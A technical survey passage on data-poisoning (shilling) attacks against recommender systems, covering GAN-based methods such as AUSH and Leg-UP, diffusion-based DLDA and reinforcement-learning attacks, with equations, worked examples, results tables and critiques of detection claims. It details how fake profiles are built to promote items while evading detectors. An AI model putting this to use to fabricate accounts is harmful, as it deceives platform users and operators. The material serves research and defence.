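A GAN can produce profiles that match real ones without learning which items people choose. *Application of WGAN-GP in recommendation and Questioning the relevance of GAN-based approaches* (2022) explains how this can happen in CFGAN, a GAN designed for recommendation, not attacks. CFGAN multiplies each generated list of clicks by the real user's clicks, which erases every item the user never clicked. Without a further penalty, the generator can output a 1 for every item and still match the real profile exactly after the multiplication, so the discriminator can't tell the two apart.

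Ratings also come in whole stars. Goodfellow notes that a GAN's generator can't have discrete outputs, because it learns from gradients, and a small change to its weights either leaves a whole-star rating unchanged or shifts it by at least a full star. The early GAN attacks therefore generate fractional ratings and round them afterwards. If the discriminator is given the unrounded ratings, it can learn to recognize fakes by their fractions, which are gone by the time the profiles reach the platform.

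### Mode collapse

A GAN may also produce nearly the same output every time, a failure called mode collapse. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to the discriminator processing each example separately. If the discriminator currently rates one kind of horror fan's profile as especially likely to be real, training moves all the fakes towards that profile, and no part of the loss pushes them apart. Once the discriminator has learned to reject that profile, the fakes all move together towards another.

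This brings back the main weakness of hand-made profiles. Each of fifty near-identical accounts might look real on its own, but anyone who compares them will notice the resemblance.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. The paradox is that in a group of only 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday. They generated celebrity faces with DCGAN, a widely used image GAN, and found that a batch of 400 had at least an even chance of containing near-duplicates. This suggests that DCGAN could produce at most about 160,000 different faces, fewer than it had trained on.

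That much variety would be enough for a small attack. A batch of 64 has a fortieth as many pairs as a batch of 400, so it would contain a duplicate about 2% of the time. But another GAN, which generated pictures of cars, had an even chance of producing a duplicate in a batch of 50. At that rate, 64 fake accounts would include a duplicate about two-thirds of the time. Accounts can also look suspiciously alike without being duplicates. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* plots real and fake profiles in two dimensions, and DCGAN's fakes cluster in a small region while the real users spread out.

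To keep the generator from producing near-identical examples, Salimans and colleagues give the discriminator a measure of how close each example is to the others in its batch, so that it can penalize examples that are too similar.

### Realism first, attack second

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) say in *Adversarial Recommendation* that they were the first to produce fake users with a GAN. They considered training one generator to make profiles both realistic and damaging, but chose a simpler two-stage procedure. They first train a GAN on real profiles and draw 64 fake profiles from it, then adjust the fake profiles' ratings towards the attacker's goal.

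The first stage uses DCGAN, which takes images as input, so each user's ratings are arranged in a rectangle, 29 by 58 for the 1,682 films of MovieLens 100K and 34 by 109 for the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M. Blanks count as zero stars, which places an unseen film just below a one-star film. DCGAN is an odd choice because it detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related, but these films are neighbours only because of their positions in the catalogue.

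The victim model is matrix factorization fitted by alternating least squares. The attacker knows the model's design and all the real ratings, and can find out what it would predict after refitting on any set of fake profiles, but does not have its gradient. Assuming the gradient is unavailable is a little artificial, because Li and colleagues had already derived an approximate one for this kind of model, but the resulting method works for any recommender that the attacker can evaluate in this way.

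### Estimating the gradient from evaluations

Let $f(X')$ be the attack loss after the recommender has refitted with the fake profiles $X'$. To learn whether a change to the profiles would help, the attacker makes the change, refits, and looks at the loss. The 64 profiles have 107,648 entries on MovieLens 100K, far too many to test one by one, so Christakopoulou and Banerjee test $K$ patterns of change that each alter many entries at once:

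$$\nabla f(X')\approx\frac1\alpha\sum_{h=1}^{K}\Big[f(X'+\alpha E_h)-f(X')\Big]E_h$$

Each pattern $E_h$ is the product of two singular vectors of the current fake profiles, one with a number for every account and one with a number for every film. Such a pattern might raise the ratings of horror films and lower those of comedies for half of the accounts, and do the reverse for the other half. If a small step along the pattern reduces the loss, the attack moves the profiles in that direction. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. It then clips the ratings to between 0 and 5.

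With $K=5$, each update takes six evaluations, so a typical attack of 21 updates takes 126 evaluations, each with its own refit. That is a small number for a simulation, but on a live platform the attacker would have to change 64 accounts and wait for the recommender to retrain 126 times.

The estimate is also coarse. Because the patterns come from the profiles, an update can only strengthen or weaken patterns already present, and anything new comes from rounding and clipping. The attack rounds all ratings to whole stars before each evaluation, so a tiny test step would change nothing. Most of the tests use $\alpha=50$, which shifts a typical entry by about 0.15 stars and so alters only ratings close to a rounding boundary.

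### What the adjusted profiles achieved

Christakopoulou and Banerjee tested attacks with an unusually wide range of goals. Their 64 fake profiles made up 6.4% of all accounts on MovieLens 100K and 1% on MovieLens 1M.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower one user's predicted rating of an unrated film | The rating fell for 68 of 70 films |
| Remove a user's top recommendation from first place | Succeeded for 134 of 135 users |
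| Remove it from the user's top ten | Succeeded for 53 of 55 users |
| Lower a film's average predicted rating by a full star | Succeeded for 6 of 29 films; for another 6, the average didn't fall at all |
| Lower the predicted ratings of a group of films | By up to 10.9%, for the films with the highest predictions |
| Increase the prediction error for a group of films | By up to 59.3%, for the films the model had predicted best |
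| Equalize the prediction errors for women and men | From 1.299 and 1.339 to 1.281 for both |

The attacks on groups used true ratings that the recommender had never been given, which a real attacker would rarely have. None of the goals was an ordinary push attack. The goal closest to a seller's interests was to demote a competitor's film for all users, and this mostly failed. The fake accounts moved different users' predictions in different directions.

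Demoting a film only for the user most likely to want it seemed to offer a way around this. For *The Joy Luck Club*, predicted ratings fell by an average of 8 stars among the five users keenest on the film, though the attack targeted only one of them. Predicted ratings rose by about 6 stars among the five least keen users. *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2019) again presents this attack as a way to reach all of a film's likeliest viewers.

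There is reason to doubt it. Changes of 6 and 8 stars on a five-star scale mean that the model's predictions ran far outside the scale. The model had 40 numbers per user and a penalty of only 0.001, so little kept it from memorizing the ratings. When such an unstable model is refit on slightly different data, its most extreme predictions tend to become less extreme, so the highest would fall and the lowest would rise even if the fake profiles were useless. The changes are measured against the model before any fake accounts were added, so they don't rule out this explanation.

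The evidence is stronger for the single-user attacks, where the adjustment itself evidently mattered. In the case that Christakopoulou and Banerjee plot, the predicted rating of the film *A Little Princess* declined over the rounds, but the film lost first place in the user's top ten only at the 17th round and left the list at the 19th.

### How realistic the profiles were

For each film, Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared the shares of real and fake accounts that left it blank or gave it one, two, three, four or five stars. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two groups have no response in common. Averaged over all films, this distance stayed close to zero even after the adjustment, as did a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

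This test is very easy to pass on MovieLens 100K because most ratings are blank. Real users rate 6.3% of the films on average, so fake accounts that rated nothing would be at a distance of only 0.063. The measure also ignores which ratings occur together. Shuffling each film's ratings among the fake accounts would remove the patterns of individual taste without changing the distance.

A second comparison does depend on the links between ratings. It uses the ten largest eigenvalues of a matrix that records how strongly the ratings of each pair of films go together, and these were similar for real and generated users. But Christakopoulou and Banerjee report this comparison only for profiles as the GAN produced them, before the adjustment. The adjustment thus preserves the shares of each rating, but nobody has shown that it preserves the links between ratings.

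*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a much worse result for DCGAN. Its version of the distance omits the halving, so empty profiles would score about 0.126 on MovieLens 100K. DCGAN's profiles scored only slightly better, at 0.113, while those from the paper's own attack, AUSH, scored 0.012.

### AUSH starts from a real person

AUSH, short for Augmented Shilling Attack, owes much of that realism to copying. It takes a real user's profile as a template and generates only a few new ratings:

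1. Choose up to three selected items whose fans the attacker wants to reach. For MovieLens, Lin and colleagues took the most-rated films of the target's genre, and elsewhere they took popular items.
2. Pick a real user with enough ratings as the template.
3. Copy some of that user's ratings, chosen at random, as fillers.
4. Feed the fillers to the generator, which outputs a rating for each selected item.
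5. Round these ratings to whole stars and give the target the highest rating.

Each fake account uses a new template, which keeps the profiles diverse. A MovieLens profile has 94 ratings, of which 90 come from a real person, three from the generator and one from the attacker. The attacker needs the real ratings but does not need access to the recommender.

The generator minimizes the sum of three losses. With $x_j$ for the template user's own rating of selected item $j$ and $\hat x_j$ for the generated one, the first two are

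$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j\left(\hat x_j-x_j\right)^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{shill}}=\sum_j\left(5-\hat x_j\right)^2$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ keeps the generated ratings close to the template user's real ratings. It also covers a sample of selected items the user never rated, for which $x_j=0$. The attack loss $L_{\text{shill}}$ pushes the generated rating of every selected item towards five stars, so that the fake accounts resemble users who like these items. The third loss is the GAN objective from above, but the generator takes the template as input instead of random numbers.

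Like the segmented attack, AUSH relies on associating the target item with items that the intended audience already likes. Its attack loss includes neither the target item nor a recommender. Its successor, Leg-UP, instead measures the attack's effect on a surrogate recommender.

### A five-film example

Suppose the attacker wants to promote an obscure horror film, has *Scream* as the only selected item, and copies two fillers.

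| | *Alien* | *Notting Hill* | *The Shining* | *Scream* | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
| Template given to the generator | 4 | | 5 | | |
| Generator's output | | | | 3.9 | |
| Finished fake profile | 4 | | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The real user gave *Scream* three stars. A generated rating of 3 would have a reconstruction loss of 0 and an attack loss of 4, and a rating of 5 would have the reverse, so both total 4. At a rating of 4, each loss is 1, which gives the lowest total, 2. If the discriminator has learned that fake accounts rate *Scream* a little too highly, the adversarial loss lowers the output slightly, here to 3.9, which rounds to 4.

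If the user had never rated *Scream*, the first two losses would balance at 2.5 stars. The fake profile would still rate the film, because AUSH always fills in every selected item. Choosing which films an account has seen was the hardest part of imitating a profile, and AUSH therefore leaves it to the template and the attacker rather than the generator.

### Promotion

Lin and colleagues tested AUSH with 50 fake accounts on MovieLens 100K, FilmTrust (780 users and 721 films), and 2,928 users of Amazon's automotive store. They attacked two forms of matrix factorization, one limited to non-negative numbers and one that replaces the product of vectors with a neural network, and two autoencoders, one for users' ratings and one for items' ratings. Each cell gives the HR@10 of five random targets after the attack, first for AUSH and then for the best of four hand-made attacks.

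| Victim | MovieLens 100K | FilmTrust | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorization | 18.5%, 17.9% (average) | 28.2%, 31.4% (random) | 5.4%, 11.3% (segmented) |
| Neural factorization | 17.0%, 11.1% (average) | 36.1%, 23.4% (average) | 2.5%, 4.3% (random) |
| User autoencoder | 20.1%, 2.3% (average) | 35.5%, 37.2% (segmented) | 0.5%, 21.7% (segmented) |
| Item autoencoder | 9.9%, 10.3% (average) | 83.3%, 85.2% (average) | 89.7%, 97.8% (segmented) |

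AUSH came first in four of the twelve cases, and in four of another twelve where the targets were obscure items. That makes 8 of 24, against 7 for the segmented attack. Lin and colleagues' claim that AUSH wins in most categories holds better for users who had given all the selected items four or five stars, among whom it had the highest hit ratio in 14 of 24 cases. An attacker who doesn't know the victim might still prefer AUSH, since each hand-made attack does very badly in at least one case.

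DCGAN's profiles almost never got the target into anyone's top ten, except on FilmTrust with non-negative factorization, where they reached 7.5%. The comparison seems to cover only the first stage of Christakopoulou and Banerjee's method, which is designed only to make profiles realistic, so it is weak evidence of how well their full attack works.

Removing parts of AUSH shows which ones make it effective. These results are for the item autoencoder on MovieLens 100K, averaged over random and obscure targets.

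| Version | HR@10, all users | HR@10, fans of the selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUSH, fillers chosen at random | 16.8% | 22.3% |
| Full AUSH, fillers with high average ratings favoured | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| No discriminator | 18.5% | 23.5% |
| Reconstruction loss only | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Adversarial loss only | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Average attack | 10.7% | 7.5% |

Training with the adversarial loss alone produced a weaker attack than the average attack from 2004, and the attack was slightly stronger without a discriminator. Adding the attack loss to the reconstruction loss raised the hit ratio by about 4 percentage points among all users and by 9 among fans of the selected items. Favouring filler items with high average ratings raised it by 5 to 6 points in both groups.

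### Detection

The discriminator is meant to make the attack harder to detect, so detection is the fairer test of it. Lin and colleagues ran an unsupervised detector, which needs no labelled examples of fakes, on attacks against ten MovieLens films. The detector performed worst on AUSH and on a version of AUSH trained only on reconstruction. AUSH's results were more consistent across the ten films than that version's, which is the clearest benefit of the discriminator in their results. Both versions use copied ratings, which must account for most of the difficulty in detecting the fakes.

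*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* reports that on MovieLens 100K the detector caught 18% of AUSH's fake profiles, and that 15% of the accounts it flagged were fake. It therefore flagged about 9 of the 50 fakes, along with about 50 real users. An operator couldn't do much with such a list, but Lin and colleagues go too far in calling the fakes "virtually undetectable". Only 5% of all accounts were fake, so a flagged account was three times as likely to be fake as one picked at random, and on FilmTrust it was about five times as likely.

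### What it means to fool the discriminator

A discriminator may return 1/2 for every profile because the generator is perfect or because the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference. The discriminator in AUSH is very weak. Its single layer multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. It cannot distinguish fake profiles from real ones if every item has the same average rating in both groups, counting blanks as zeros. Average-attack profiles would meet this condition for every item except the target if they included each filler film as often as real users rate it, even though they would lack the correlations between ratings that users' tastes create.

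Arora and Zhang cite a theoretical result that a generator can nearly fool a discriminator of size $n$ with only about $n\log n$ different outputs. In their experiments with faces, the variety of the output grew with the size of the discriminator, then levelled off.

The generator also trains against a single discriminator and corrects only the flaws that this discriminator detects. A fairer test, described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), is to train a new discriminator after the generator is finished and try it on examples that neither network has seen. This is closer to the position of a platform that has caught one batch of fake accounts and is looking for the next. Similarly, Salimans and colleagues found that people became better at spotting generated images after getting feedback on their mistakes.

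A platform can also compare accounts with one another, which the discriminator in AUSH does not do. Each fake MovieLens profile shares 90 identical ratings with an older account, which would almost never happen between two unrelated users. A search for near-copies should find these fakes easily, but detection would be harder in the automotive store, where a profile copies only four ratings. The target item's ratings can also reveal the attack, however natural each account looks. The obscure MovieLens targets had at most one rating each, so after the attack each had 50 five-star ratings from new accounts and at most one other rating.

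## Training the generator to promote an item as well as to look real

If a GAN's fake profiles matched real ones perfectly, they would barely change the recommender's predictions, because the model would in effect be training on a slightly larger sample of the same population. In the earlier matrix-factorization example with a frozen account, a fake rating $x$ moves a film's factor by $0.2(x-0.375)$, where 0.375 is the rating that the model already predicts. A rating further from that prediction moves the factor more but is also more likely to be detected.

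Attackers can put both aims into one generator loss:

$$L_G=-\mathbb E\big[\log D(G(z))\big]+\beta\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

The first term falls when the discriminator classifies the fake profiles as real, and the second falls when the attack promotes the target item more. The weight $\beta$ sets how much realism the attacker will give up for promotion. At $\beta=0$ the method is an ordinary GAN, and at a very large $\beta$ it is a gradient attack that generates its ratings with a neural network.

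Suppose in the film example the penalty for looking unusual is $(x-0.375)^2$ and the reward is $\beta$ times the film's gain. The best fake rating is $0.1\beta$ above the prediction. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the film's gain but quadruples the penalty, so a little promotion adds only a small penalty, which rises quickly as promotion increases.

Real users' tastes vary, and an attacker can imitate the users whose tastes favour the target item. Each fake account may then look genuine, although the batch contains too many accounts of one kind.

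### How Leg-UP builds a profile

*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* describes Leg-UP, the successor to AUSH. For each fake account, it does the following:

1. Pick a real user at random as the template and keep at most a fixed number of that user's ratings.
2. Feed these ratings to an autoencoder, which compresses them into 128 numbers and outputs a preference between 0 and 1 for each of the same items.
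3. Convert the preferences into whole stars, using thresholds learned separately for each account. At a preference of 0.85, a generous account may give five stars and a picky one four.
4. Give the target five stars.

AUSH copies most of a fake profile's ratings unchanged from a real user. Leg-UP changes the ratings, so a search for identical ratings would find fewer matches, but it still takes all of a fake profile's filler items from one real user.

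The attack loss is the one that Tang and colleagues use, measured on a WRMF surrogate, and Leg-UP differentiates through only the last step of the surrogate's training to save memory. Its discriminator has two hidden layers, where AUSH's has none. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Generate fakes from a batch of templates and train the discriminator to separate them from real profiles.
2. Generate new fakes and train the surrogate for some steps on the real and fake data together.
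3. Hold the discriminator and the surrogate fixed and update the generator.

The published objective adds the attack loss and the discriminator's term without a weight, which corresponds to $\beta=1$, but the two terms differ greatly in scale because the attack loss is a sum over all real users and the discriminator's term is an average. On MovieLens 100K, a surrogate that scores all 1,682 films equally would give an attack loss of about 7,000, while a discriminator that rates profiles as equally likely to be real or fake would contribute about 0.7. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes the training as alternating between an attack phase and an adversarial phase. If so, the number and size of the steps in each phase set the balance between the two goals, instead of $\beta$.

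### Getting a gradient through whole stars

If an account gives five stars only when its preference is above 0.8, it gives four stars to a film with a preference of 0.75. Raising the preference to 0.76 still gives four stars, so the attack loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Training therefore can't use the gradient to reach 0.81, which would have been better. AUSH avoids this problem by rounding only after training, but rounding an output of 4.8 that minimized the loss to a 5 may increase the loss.

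Leg-UP addresses this by replacing the jump with three connected straight lines during training. For a threshold of 0.8, the first line rises from 0 to 0.1 as the preference goes from 0 to 0.7, the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the preference goes from 0.7 to 0.9, and the third rises from 0.9 to 1 as the preference goes from 0.9 to 1.

| Preference | Fifth star under the real rule | Value on the lines | Slope of the lines |
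|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 0.54 | 4 |

If a fifth star would lower the attack loss by 0.5, the slope of the loss at 0.75 is $-0.5\times4=-2$, counting only this threshold. A step size of 0.03 then raises the preference by 0.06, to 0.81, and the finished profile gives the film five stars. Training can also move the threshold. Lowering it to 0.74 would also have given this film five stars, but it would have lowered the preference needed for five stars on every other film the account rates.

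### Leg-UP's tests

The tests covered six recommenders on seven data sets, always with 50 fake accounts, which is between 0.6% and 6.4% of the number of real users. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 in 30 of the 42 cases, the segmented attack in eight, and Tang and colleagues' attack in two. Tang and colleagues' attack had no limit on its profile length, which should have helped it. But it unrolled only the last training step, and in Tang and colleagues' own tests, unrolling fewer steps weakened the attack.

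The main comparison leaves out AUSH, but a separate test on three data sets includes it. Each cell gives HR@10 for Leg-UP, then for AUSH. SVD is another form of matrix factorization, and Slope One predicts ratings from the average differences between pairs of items.

| Victim | MovieLens 100K | FilmTrust | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorization | 24.6%, 18.5% | 34.4%, 28.2% | 16.4%, 14.7% |
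| SVD | 85.8%, 55.2% | 95.9%, 92.5% | 87.8%, 86.5% |
| Slope One | 58.4%, 2.6% | 40.6%, 6.8% | 11.3%, 8.7% |
| Neural factorization | 18.3%, 31.3% | 45.5%, 68.7% | 33.3%, 37.1% |
| User autoencoder | 64.5%, 20.1% | 100.0%, 35.5% | 63.7%, 80.0% |
| Item autoencoder | 1.5%, 9.9% | 71.8%, 83.3% | 99.6%, 99.6% |

Leg-UP wins 12 of the 18 comparisons, one of them by a very small margin. It loses all three comparisons on neural factorization, so optimizing against a factorization surrogate didn't help in every case.

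I would not put much weight on small differences here.

Against neural factorization, 38 fake accounts in the automotive store achieved an HR@10 of 38.5%, while 64 achieved only 32.2%. More accounts should not make an attack weaker, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On FilmTrust, HR@10 rose with the number of accounts, as expected, from 10% with 25 accounts to 45% with 50 and 62% with 75.

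The next table shows the effect of replacing one part of Leg-UP. The second column counts the cases, out of 18, in which the altered version had a higher HR@10 than the full one. The remaining columns give the share of fake profiles that a detector caught.

| Version | Stronger than full Leg-UP | Caught, MovieLens | Caught, FilmTrust | Caught, Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Leg-UP | | 36% | 36% | 2% |
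| AUSH, with its reconstruction loss | 6 | 18% | 32% | 7% |
| Ordinary rounding | 3 | 16% | 21% | 4% |
| One learned number per item, no autoencoder | 5 | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| No discriminator | 9 | 46% | 45% | 2% |

On MovieLens and FilmTrust, the surrogate loss, the learned thresholds and the autoencoder each usually made the attack stronger, but also made it easier to detect. The thresholds increased detection the most, more than doubling the share of fake accounts caught on MovieLens. The discriminator instead helped about five of the 50 fake accounts escape detection on each of these data sets. It weakened promotion on all six MovieLens victims but strengthened it on all six in the automotive store.

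The paper calls Leg-UP "virtually undetectable", which is a fair description for the automotive store, where each profile has only four fillers to examine. On MovieLens, the detector flagged about 54 accounts, of which 18 were fake. That is too inaccurate for automatic bans, but a human investigator could still use the list.

### Influence scores, item graphs and a second GAN

Leg-UP has to keep retraining a surrogate to test its profiles. *Triple Adversarial Learning for Influence based Poisoning Attack in Recommender Systems* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) introduces TrialAttack, which instead trains the generator and discriminator together with an influence module. This module uses a new approximation to estimate how much each fake user contributes to the attack. The paper reports stronger and less detectable attacks than earlier methods on three data sets. It also offers a proof that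 the generated profiles approach the distribution of real ratings while the attack remains efficient. Profiles that matched that distribution exactly could not promote the target.

GOAT, from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, has no attack loss at all. It takes most of a profile's items from a real user and leaves out items that few people have rated. If too few remain, it adds others, preferably ones linked to them in a graph that joins items rated by the same person. A generator then turns random numbers into ratings, with the loss

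$$L_G=-D(G(z))+\psi\,\frac1k\,\|G(z)-x\|^2$$

where $k$ is the number of ratings, $x$ holds the real values and $\psi=10$. The second term penalizes abnormal ratings. GOAT gives the target four stars instead of five, to be less conspicuous.

The graph convolution in the generator blends each item's internal vector with those of the other items in the profile, which smooths out extreme ratings. But the generator computes the strength of the links between items from random numbers, without information about which items it is rating. The discriminator's real examples are the items' average ratings, not one person's ratings. GOAT therefore learns to give moderate ratings more than to imitate a person's preferences, and in one typical pattern all its ratings lie between three and four stars.

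Even so, GOAT did well with large budgets. On data from the Chinese film site Douban, with 5% fake accounts (about 142), it raised a single target's HR@10 on BPR from zero to 63.6%. Fang and colleagues' influence-function attack reached 39.5% and AUSH 17.6%. With 3% fake accounts, GOAT reached only 3.2%, and with 1% none of the attacks achieved anything. But on Ciao, a British review site, GOAT reached only 3.5% on BPR with 5% fake accounts, while a simple mixture of hand-made attacks reached 6.9%.

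Wu and colleagues suggest that badly chosen filler items can weaken the promotion of the target. AUSH copies real users' high ratings for other items, so its accounts promote those items as well. A simpler explanation may be that BPR was used in its standard form, which ignores star ratings. GOAT's advantage would then come from its choice of items, not from the GAN.

GSA-GANs (2022) uses two GAN modules, one to make fake profiles resemble real ones and one to make them harmful. Its code, *GSA_GANs*, has separate versions for recommenders whose parameters can change and for those whose parameters are fixed. The comparison attacks in the code are all hand-made, so beating them would not show that two modules work better than one combined loss.

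### Adding age, gender and occupation

Some recommenders also use personal details such as age, gender and occupation, which Leg-UP's profiles lack. Wang and Du extended Leg-UP by copying these details from real users and generating ratings to match. A small network converts the details into numbers that scale and shift the generator's internal values, and the discriminator scores how well the ratings and details fit together.

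They also addressed an instability in Leg-UP, whose profiles tended to be best after the first few training rounds and then got worse. They replaced the autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each template as a range of possible codes instead of a single point, and the discriminator with a Wasserstein critic, which gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. Limiting how steeply this score can change keeps the generator's gradient usable.

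On MovieLens 100K, 50 fake accounts with at most 36 ratings each put the most successful of five target items into the top-five recommendations of 56.9% of users. Leg-UP's original architecture, with the same details added, reached 29.9%. The detector from the Leg-UP tests caught 18% of the fake accounts in the first attack and 16% of those in the second.

A second detector had an AUROC of 0.30. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user, so guessing would give 0.5. Wang and Du treat a low value as a sign of stealth, but a value this far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users. An operator who reversed the ranking would get an AUROC of 0.70.

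In another of their tests, which used ratings alone, imitating only helpful users made one version of the attack more effective but easier to detect. When they drew templates from groups of real users who rated the target highly, HR@5 rose from 13.1% to 21.0%, and the share of fakes caught rose from 29% to 78%.

The extension also depends on a surrogate that handles personal details in much the same way as the victim. On a sample of MovieLens 1M, the best HR@5 was 40.9% against a neural recommender that merges personal details and ratings at the start, but 0.3% against one that also feeds the details directly into the prediction. With the details removed, the profiles failed against recommenders that use only ratings.

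### Diffusion instead of an adversarial game

A diffusion model generates examples by learning to remove noise. In training, it mixes a real example $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The share $a_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, until almost only noise is left. A network is trained to predict $\varepsilon$ from $z_t$, with the squared error as its loss. If $z_0=1$, $a_t=0.64$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the mixture $z_t$ is $0.8+0.3=1.1$. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, the original can be recovered as $(1.1-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=1$. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

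The network trains without a discriminator. It learns to predict the noise added to each training example, so its target doesn't change as it improves, and it can't succeed by repeating one profile that a discriminator currently classifies as real.

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, built their attack DLDA on this idea:

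1. Train a recommender on a quarter of the interactions to get a vector for every user and item.
2. Train the diffusion model on the vectors of active real users. It also receives the vector of a target item and that of a real user who interacted with it.
3. Generate a new user vector from noise and score every item against it.
4. Draw the number of clicks at random, click the highest-scoring items, and add the targets.

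An earlier diffusion attack, ToDA, used only the target item as guidance, and according to Qiao and colleagues its fake users bunched together. DLDA therefore adds a penalty to the noise-prediction loss:

$$L=L_{\text{noise}}+\lambda\,\log\,\mathbb E_{i\ne j}\Big[e^{-\|m_i-m_j\|^2/\tau}\Big]$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the network's internal vectors for two users, $\tau$ sets the distance over which the penalty pushes them apart, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Neither term measures how well the attack promotes the target item. DLDA promotes the item by linking it to the tastes of people who already chose it, much as the segmented attack does.

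Qiao and colleagues tested DLDA on five recommenders and three data sets with unpopular target items. DLDA had a higher HR@50 than AUSH, the only other GAN attack in the comparison, in all 15 cases. On MovieLens 100K with LightGCN, HR@50 rose from 1.0% to 1.6% with AUSH and to 2.2% with DLDA, gains of about 5 and 11 users. DLDA's largest advantage over AUSH in percentage points was on Douban with the EGCF recommender, where AUSH gained about 20 users and DLDA about 52. AUSH was a weak baseline on MovieLens 100K, where it did worse than the random attack against three of the five recommenders. The comparison didn't include Leg-UP, which usually beats AUSH.

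Every attack had a budget of 1% fake accounts, with five targets and a stated limit on each account equal to the average user's activity. But DLDA varies the length of its profiles, and Qiao and colleagues don't report how many clicks each attack used, so the total number of clicks may have differed.

For detection, they compared the fakes with real MovieLens 100K users on several measures, including these:

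| Measure | Real users | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre of the real users | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Variance of that distance | 0.345 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Likelihood, given where real users lie | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Normality score from a one-class classifier | −2.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Anomaly score from a graph-based detector | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Qiao and colleagues count a more typical score as stealthier. By that standard, AUSH beats DLDA on five of their seven measures, which contradicts their claim that DLDA is harder to detect. But the standard is doubtful, because real users score as less typical than the fake users from either attack. If stealth means scoring like a real user, DLDA does better than AUSH on five of the six measures that have a value for real users.

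DLDA and AUSH both produce fake users who are too typical and too alike. The distances of DLDA's fakes from the centre vary a twelfth as much as those of real users, and AUSH's vary a sixty-fourth as much. DLDA's spreading penalty did little to correct this, raising the variance only from 0.026 to 0.029, and on Douban the attack promoted its targets better without the penalty. None of the measures shows what share of fakes a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

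## Treating ratings as actions in a reinforcement-learning problem

An attacker who has no model to differentiate and no real profiles to imitate can still learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards.

### The decision process

Researchers write such problems as Markov decision processes. *DRLAttack* (2025) sets up a typical one for push attacks:

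- The state $s_t$ is the list of items that a fake account has clicked before step $t$. It starts empty.
- The action $a_t$ is the next item to click. With star ratings, an action would be an item and a rating together, so the 1,682 films of MovieLens 100K would give 8,410 possible actions.
- The transition appends the chosen item to the list.
- The reward is the number of users whose top K recommendations contain the target. It arrives only after every fake account has finished its profile and the recommender has trained on the result.
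- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the further ahead it lies.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Fake profiles meet this condition only roughly, because the reward also depends on what the attacker's other accounts have clicked. In DRLAttack, the accounts choose their items independently and share a single reward, so an account that clicked nothing useful gets as much credit as one whose clicks produced the entire reward.

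### Learning from the reward alone

The agent's policy $\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The parameters $\phi$ are usually the weights of a neural network that belongs to the attacker. Write $\tau$ for a complete set of fake clicks and $R(\tau)$ for the reward it earns. The attacker wants the $\phi$ with the highest expected reward:

$$J(\phi)=\sum_\tau p_\phi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

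Changing $\phi$ changes how likely the agent is to produce each set of clicks, but not what the platform does with a given set. Only $p_\phi(\tau)$ has a slope, and the result is

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb E\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. It depends on the recommender only through the number $R(\tau)$, so the attacker never needs to compute $\partial\theta^*/\partial X'$, the term that made the earlier attacks so laborious. The method also needs neither Tang and colleagues' threshold nor Leg-UP's sloping lines to handle discrete clicks, because the probabilities of those clicks change smoothly.

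Suppose a fake account clicks the target and one filler, which is *Alien* or *Notting Hill* with equal probability. Six users see the target if the filler is *Alien*, and two if it is *Notting Hill*. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes *Alien* more likely. When the two films are equally likely, the slope of the log-probability is 0.5 for *Alien* and $-0.5$ for *Notting Hill*. A trial with *Alien* therefore gives an estimate of $6\times0.5=3$, and one with *Notting Hill* gives $2\times(-0.5)=-1$. Their average, 1, is the true slope of the expected reward. But an attacker who tries *Notting Hill* first will move the policy in the wrong direction, because any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely.

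The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward so far, and update the policy with

$$\phi\ \leftarrow\ \phi+\alpha\,\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

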